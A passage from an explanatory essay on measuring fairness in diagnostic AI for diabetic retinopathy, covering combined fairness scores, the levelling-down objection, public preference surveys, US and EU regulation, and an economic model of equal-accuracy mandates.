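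| α | Appearance-optimised | DR-status-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 10.25 |

The appearance-optimised model scores higher when α is below 0.3, and the DR-status-optimised model scores higher when α is above 0.3. At 0.3, narrowing the gap by one point raises the score as much as gaining about 0.43 points of accuracy.

The break-even weight depends on the mix of patients. If 80% of patients were lighter-skinned and the group accuracies held, overall accuracy would be 77.0% for the appearance-optimised model and 71.9% for the DR-status-optimised model. The gaps would not change, but the break-even weight would rise to about 0.42. With the disease rates in the screening example, no weight would favour the DR-status-optimised model, because the appearance-optimised model has both higher accuracy and a smaller gap.

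Paul and colleagues report results for fairness weights of 0.5 and 0.75 as illustrations, and want ethicists and policymakers to help choose the weight. In one of their experiments, whether a change counted as an improvement depended on the weight. They trained models to predict whether technology workers had sought treatment for mental illness. Adding random noise during training raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8% but widened the accuracy gap between men and women from 20.7 points to 24.1. The change scored +0.6 with a weight of 0.5 and −1.4 with a weight of 0.75. For women, the group with less accurate predictions, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 55.8%.

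Equity-scaled AUROC has no adjustable weight. The usual formula is

equity-scaled AUROC = AUROC / (1 + Σ_g |AUROC − AUROC_g|)

where AUROC_g is the value for group g. If overall AUROC is 0.80 and two groups have 0.85 and 0.75, the score is 0.80 / 1.10, or about 0.73.

The AUROC gap was 0.08 for the appearance-optimised retinal model and 0.05 for the DR-status-optimised one. If each model's overall AUROC lies between its two group values, the appearance-optimised model scores higher under the formula only if its overall AUROC is at least 2.9% higher, for example 0.823 compared with 0.80. Applying the formula to accuracy instead gives 0.695 for the appearance-optimised model and 0.714 for the DR-status-optimised one.

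The equity-scaled score can rise without the groups becoming more equal. In *Equitable deep learning for diabetic retinopathy detection* (Shi, Afzal and colleagues, 2024), a training method that adjusts how much each example counts raised overall AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90 on colour photographs. With patients grouped by race, the equity-scaled score rose from 0.83 to 0.84. Dividing overall AUROC by the equity-scaled score and subtracting one suggests a total disparity of about 0.06 before and 0.07 after. Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether the disparity grew, but the score probably rose because the model had become more accurate.

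### When a combined score rewards worse care

Both scores can be higher for a model that is worse for everybody. Paul and colleagues tested two simple remedies on their baseline retinal model, which was right for 77.0% of the better-served group and 66.5% of the worse-served group. One remedy added synthetic images to the training data, and the other used extra labelled images to set a separate threshold for each group.

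| | Synthetic images | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-served group | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 69.5% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy gap | 7.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Score with α = 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Score with α = 0.75 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The model with separate thresholds is less accurate for both groups, yet it scores higher with either weight. These differences are within the margin of error, but the ranking by score would be the same if the figures were exact.

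The reason is visible when the score is rewritten in terms of each group's accuracy. With two equally large groups, it equals a constant plus

(1 − 3α) / 2 × (accuracy in the better-served group) + (1 + α) / 2 × (accuracy in the worse-served group)

If α is above one third, the first coefficient is negative, so the score rises whenever the better-served group gets worse results. Both published weights are above one third. For the two retinal models, only weights between 0.30 and 0.33 favour the DR-status-optimised model without rewarding errors among lighter-skinned patients.

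Equity scaling has the same flaw. When the formula is applied to accuracy in two equally large groups, reducing accuracy for the better-served group raises the score if the other group's accuracy is above 50%. A hospital can guard against this by comparing the models group by group before calculating any combined score. It should discard any model that is worse for one group and better for none.

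With a weight of 0.5, the DR-status-optimised model leads by 2 points, but the margin of sampling error is about 7 points if the two models' errors are independent. Another sample of 400 images could reverse that ranking, as well as those by overall accuracy, gap and worst-group accuracy. The DR-status-optimised model's half-point lead in worst-group accuracy is especially doubtful because the appearance-optimised model found more disease on the larger set of diseased darker-skin retinas.

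### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

A developer could raise the appearance-optimised model's combined score by deliberately making it misdiagnose 15 lighter-skinned patients whom it had diagnosed correctly. Accuracy would then be 71% in both groups, which would close the gap and raise the score, with a weight of 0.5, from 6.5 to 8.4. But no darker-skinned patient would be better off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an objection to egalitarianism based on this kind of case, which he called the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even when doing so harms some people and helps nobody, and many people find that hard to accept.

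Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the levelling-down objection to debiasing. They argue that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, and that studies rarely report the information needed to justify levelling down. They propose "levelling up" instead, with a minimum standard that every group must reach, such as 80% sensitivity. Baumann also identifies cases in which fairness constraints make some subgroups significantly worse off.

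Egalitarians have several good replies to the levelling-down objection. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect but denies that it is better overall, because equality is one value among several and welfare can outweigh it. This answers the objection, but it also means that a small gap between groups can't by itself justify choosing a model.

Sune Holm (2023), in *Egalitarianism and Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that parity may matter because of how a gap between groups arose. On this view, the injustice is in how people were treated, so an egalitarian need not say it would be better if everyone got equally bad diagnoses. If a developer left darker-skinned patients out of the training data without good reason, those patients have a legitimate complaint. But the natural remedy is to collect the missing data, and making the model worse for other patients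 does not repair the wrong.

A performance gap between groups can also do harm that a test set doesn't show. Patients who learn that a classifier works worse for people like them may avoid screening. Requiring parity also gives developers a reason to improve the model for the worse-served group. If there is evidence for these effects, they could justify some loss of accuracy. But levelling down can also damage trust, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it can cause stigma and a loss of solidarity between groups.

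The egalitarian case is strongest when care is scarce. If a clinic can see only 100 referred patients a week, every unnecessary referral from one group may take a place from someone in the other, so reducing referrals in the better-served group could help the worse-served group. However, this argument does not support the DR-status-optimised model, which refers 185 of the 400 test patients, compared with 161 for the appearance-optimised model. The difference is mostly due to more false alarms among lighter-skinned patients.

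### What patients and the public prefer

Many people will give up some total benefit for equality in health care. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints* (1996), Ubel, DeKay and colleagues asked 568 prospective jurors, 74 medical ethicists and 73 experts in medical decision making to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. With a fixed budget, a health service could offer the cheaper test to everyone and save 1,000 lives, or the better test to half the population and save 1,100.

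| Respondents | Chose the cheaper test for everyone |
|---|---|
| Prospective jurors | 56% |
| Medical ethicists | 53% |
| Decision-making experts | 41% |

Choosing the cheaper test gives screening to the half of the population that would otherwise go without it, so it isn't levelling down. The result therefore supports sharing a benefit more widely, even if the total benefit is somewhat smaller, but it doesn't show that people would accept worse care for one group when no other group gains.

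In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2017) estimated how much weight people give to the worse off. They asked 246 members of the public to choose between policies that improved total health and policies that reduced inequality. The median answers implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth of society is worth six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

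That is a strong preference for the worse off, but it is well below the 13-to-1 weight needed to favour the DR-status-optimised model. The comparison is rough because it treats skin groups like income groups and assumes that every correct diagnosis brings the same health benefit.

For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 adults in Denmark, who chose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital AI systems that differed in six features. In the statistical analysis, a doctor's final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total importance of these features, an explanation of the decision for 27.3%, and testing for discrimination for 14.8%. The other three features, including accuracy, together accounted for the remaining 11.1%.

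People may still care about accuracy, because the weight of a feature in such a survey depends on the range of options. Accuracy would probably have mattered more if some systems had been very inaccurate. The survey also included a question about whether a system had been tested for discrimination, and a system can pass such a test without being equally accurate for every group.

People may also mean something different by fairness than clinical researchers do. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked online participants which of two algorithms discriminated more. Demographic parity matched their answers best, both for predicting crime and for skin cancer risk. That measure suits diagnosis badly, so a hospital that consults patients should describe the consequences of each model, such as the number of missed cases in each group,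 instead of asking which model seems fair.

### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on tools that support clinical decisions. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines these tools to include automated and non-automated ones, so the rule covers both neural networks and simple calculators.

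The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, has three parts:

- Hospitals and other covered providers must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as inputs.
- For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

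The last two duties took effect in May 2025. None of the three requires equal accuracy or error rates across groups. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) explains that a difference in accuracy between groups is not necessarily unlawful, and that HHS declined to make providers strictly liable for how they use these tools.

A classifier that takes only a retinal photograph doesn't use race as an input, although it may detect signs of race in the image. The duties to identify and reduce risk therefore don't clearly apply to its use, and how far the general ban reaches is unsettled. But when HHS proposed the rule, it listed among its concerns scoring systems that perform differently by race, even when race is not an input.

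The rule does not mention group-specific thresholds. It sets duties for tools that use race or sex, which implies that it doesn't ban such inputs outright. But if a hospital sets thresholds by race, two patients with the same score can receive different care, which could lead to a claim of intentional discrimination. The hospital would have a better defence if it could show that the scores were miscalibrated and that the different thresholds gave the same care to patients with the same true risk. Setting thresholds by X-ray view, as described earlier, would avoid much of this problem.

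Enforcement has changed more than the text of the rule. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately and without public consultation.

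According to the National Law Review, a 2001 Supreme Court decision had left only the government, rather than private individuals, able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights* (Lucas, 2026) quotes the director of the HHS civil rights office as saying that the department will not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". That makes federal pressure for racial parity unlikely for now, and it suggests that officials would disapprove of thresholds set by race.

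The rule on clinical tools was still in force in October 2026, according to Luan and colleagues. A federal court had struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider 2024 regulation, but HHS told providers in June 2026 that the regulation's core protections remained.

Where disparate-impact law still applies, a court may ask whether the decision maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. Wilms and Heitz point out that the Pareto frontier can help answer this. If a hospital's model lies far from the frontier, there may be a less discriminatory alternative that performs just as well. If it lies on the frontier, reducing inequality any further would lower performance, and the court must decide whether the hospital should accept that loss.

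### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. Most diagnostic classifiers fall into this category. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended for. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system works for particular groups.

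These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves it to 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't require parity, so a developer could find a gap, take reasonable steps to reduce it, report what remains and still comply. The Act also doesn't specify whether a hospital may use different thresholds for different groups. It lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but that permission covers building and testing a system and doesn't authorise doctors to treat patients differently.

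Other EU law limits such differences. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and bars less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin. As in the United States, thresholds that correct miscalibrated scores would be easier to defend than thresholds that override a guideline to equalise error rates.

### Could a mandate for equal accuracy harm disadvantaged patients?

A government could go further and require equal accuracy. Luan and colleagues use an economic model to examine what might happen. It contains no patient data. Instead, it works out how a profit-seeking AI company and a doctor would respond to different rules:

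1. The company chooses the AI's accuracy for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, and the company earns a fee each time the doctor uses the AI.
2. The doctor must choose between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient, and starts with some degree of confidence in each.
3. The doctor decides whether to consult the AI. Each use imposes a cost on the patient, such as a fee or discomfort, and earns the doctor a payment.
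4. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and its advice leads to the wrong treatment for a patient in that group, the doctor may face a legal penalty.

The doctor consults the AI only when unsure which treatment is right, and then follows its advice. The payment makes the doctor consult it too often, while the penalty discourages the doctor from using it for disadvantaged patients.

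A numerical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 units of health and each use of the AI costs the patient 20. The doctor values the payment as much as 16 units of the patient's health. Improving accuracy costs twice as much for the disadvantaged group, the groups are equally large, and the legal penalty is negligible. With a suitable fee, the model's formulas give these results:

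| | Company chooses freely | Equal accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, advantaged group | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy, disadvantaged group | 65% | 70% |
| Cases in which the doctor uses AI, advantaged group | 52% | 32% |
| Cases in which the doctor uses AI, disadvantaged group | 22% | 32% |
| Average effect of AI on health, advantaged group | −1.6 units | −2.6 units |
| Average effect of AI on health, disadvantaged group | −2.3 units | −2.6 units |

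The mandate harms both groups. The company complies mainly by reducing accuracy for the advantaged group, because that is cheaper than raising it for the disadvantaged group. Disadvantaged patients get a better AI, but the doctor now uses it for more of them, including many who would be better off without it.

Legal penalties can have uneven effects too. In the same example, raising the penalty from zero first reduces AI use for disadvantaged patients from 22% of cases to about 19%. When the doctor weighs the penalty as heavily as about 7 units of health, the company switches to equal accuracy, and use rises to 32%.

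The result about harm depends heavily on the cost to patients. In the example, both groups would have been better off without the AI even before the mandate. For the disadvantaged group, this follows from the model's equations. When the penalty is negligible, a mandate can harm these patients only if the AI was already doing them more harm than good, because the doctor was using it for the payment.

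If each use cost patients 10 units instead of 20, and the doctor valued the payment at 6 units instead of 16, the doctor would use the AI equally often. But the mandate would then raise the AI's average effect on disadvantaged patients from −0.1 units to +0.6. It would still reduce the average benefit to advantaged patients, from 3.6 units to 0.6. Luan and colleagues also find that the mandate helps disadvantaged patients if using AI damages a doctor's reputation enough to outweigh the payment, since the doctor then has no reason to overuse it.

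With a larger penalty, a mandate in the model can also do harm by removing the doctor's legal exposure, which had been limiting overuse. This result assumes that equal accuracy ends that exposure. The actual rule doesn't guarantee this, and a doctor could still face claims that the model leaves out, such as malpractice. The model also assumes that doctors know the AI's accuracy for each group, which few hospitals have enough patients to measure well.

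Luan and colleagues therefore suggest pairing accuracy standards with rules on payment and appropriate use. In the example, a doctor with no financial reason to use the AI would never consult it for disadvantaged patients at 65% accuracy, because it could add at most 15 units of health at a cost of 20. The doctor would still use it for advantaged patients at 80% accuracy, in the 20% of cases where it does more good than harm. Requiring equal accuracy would then take that benefit away from advantaged patients without helping disadvantaged patients.
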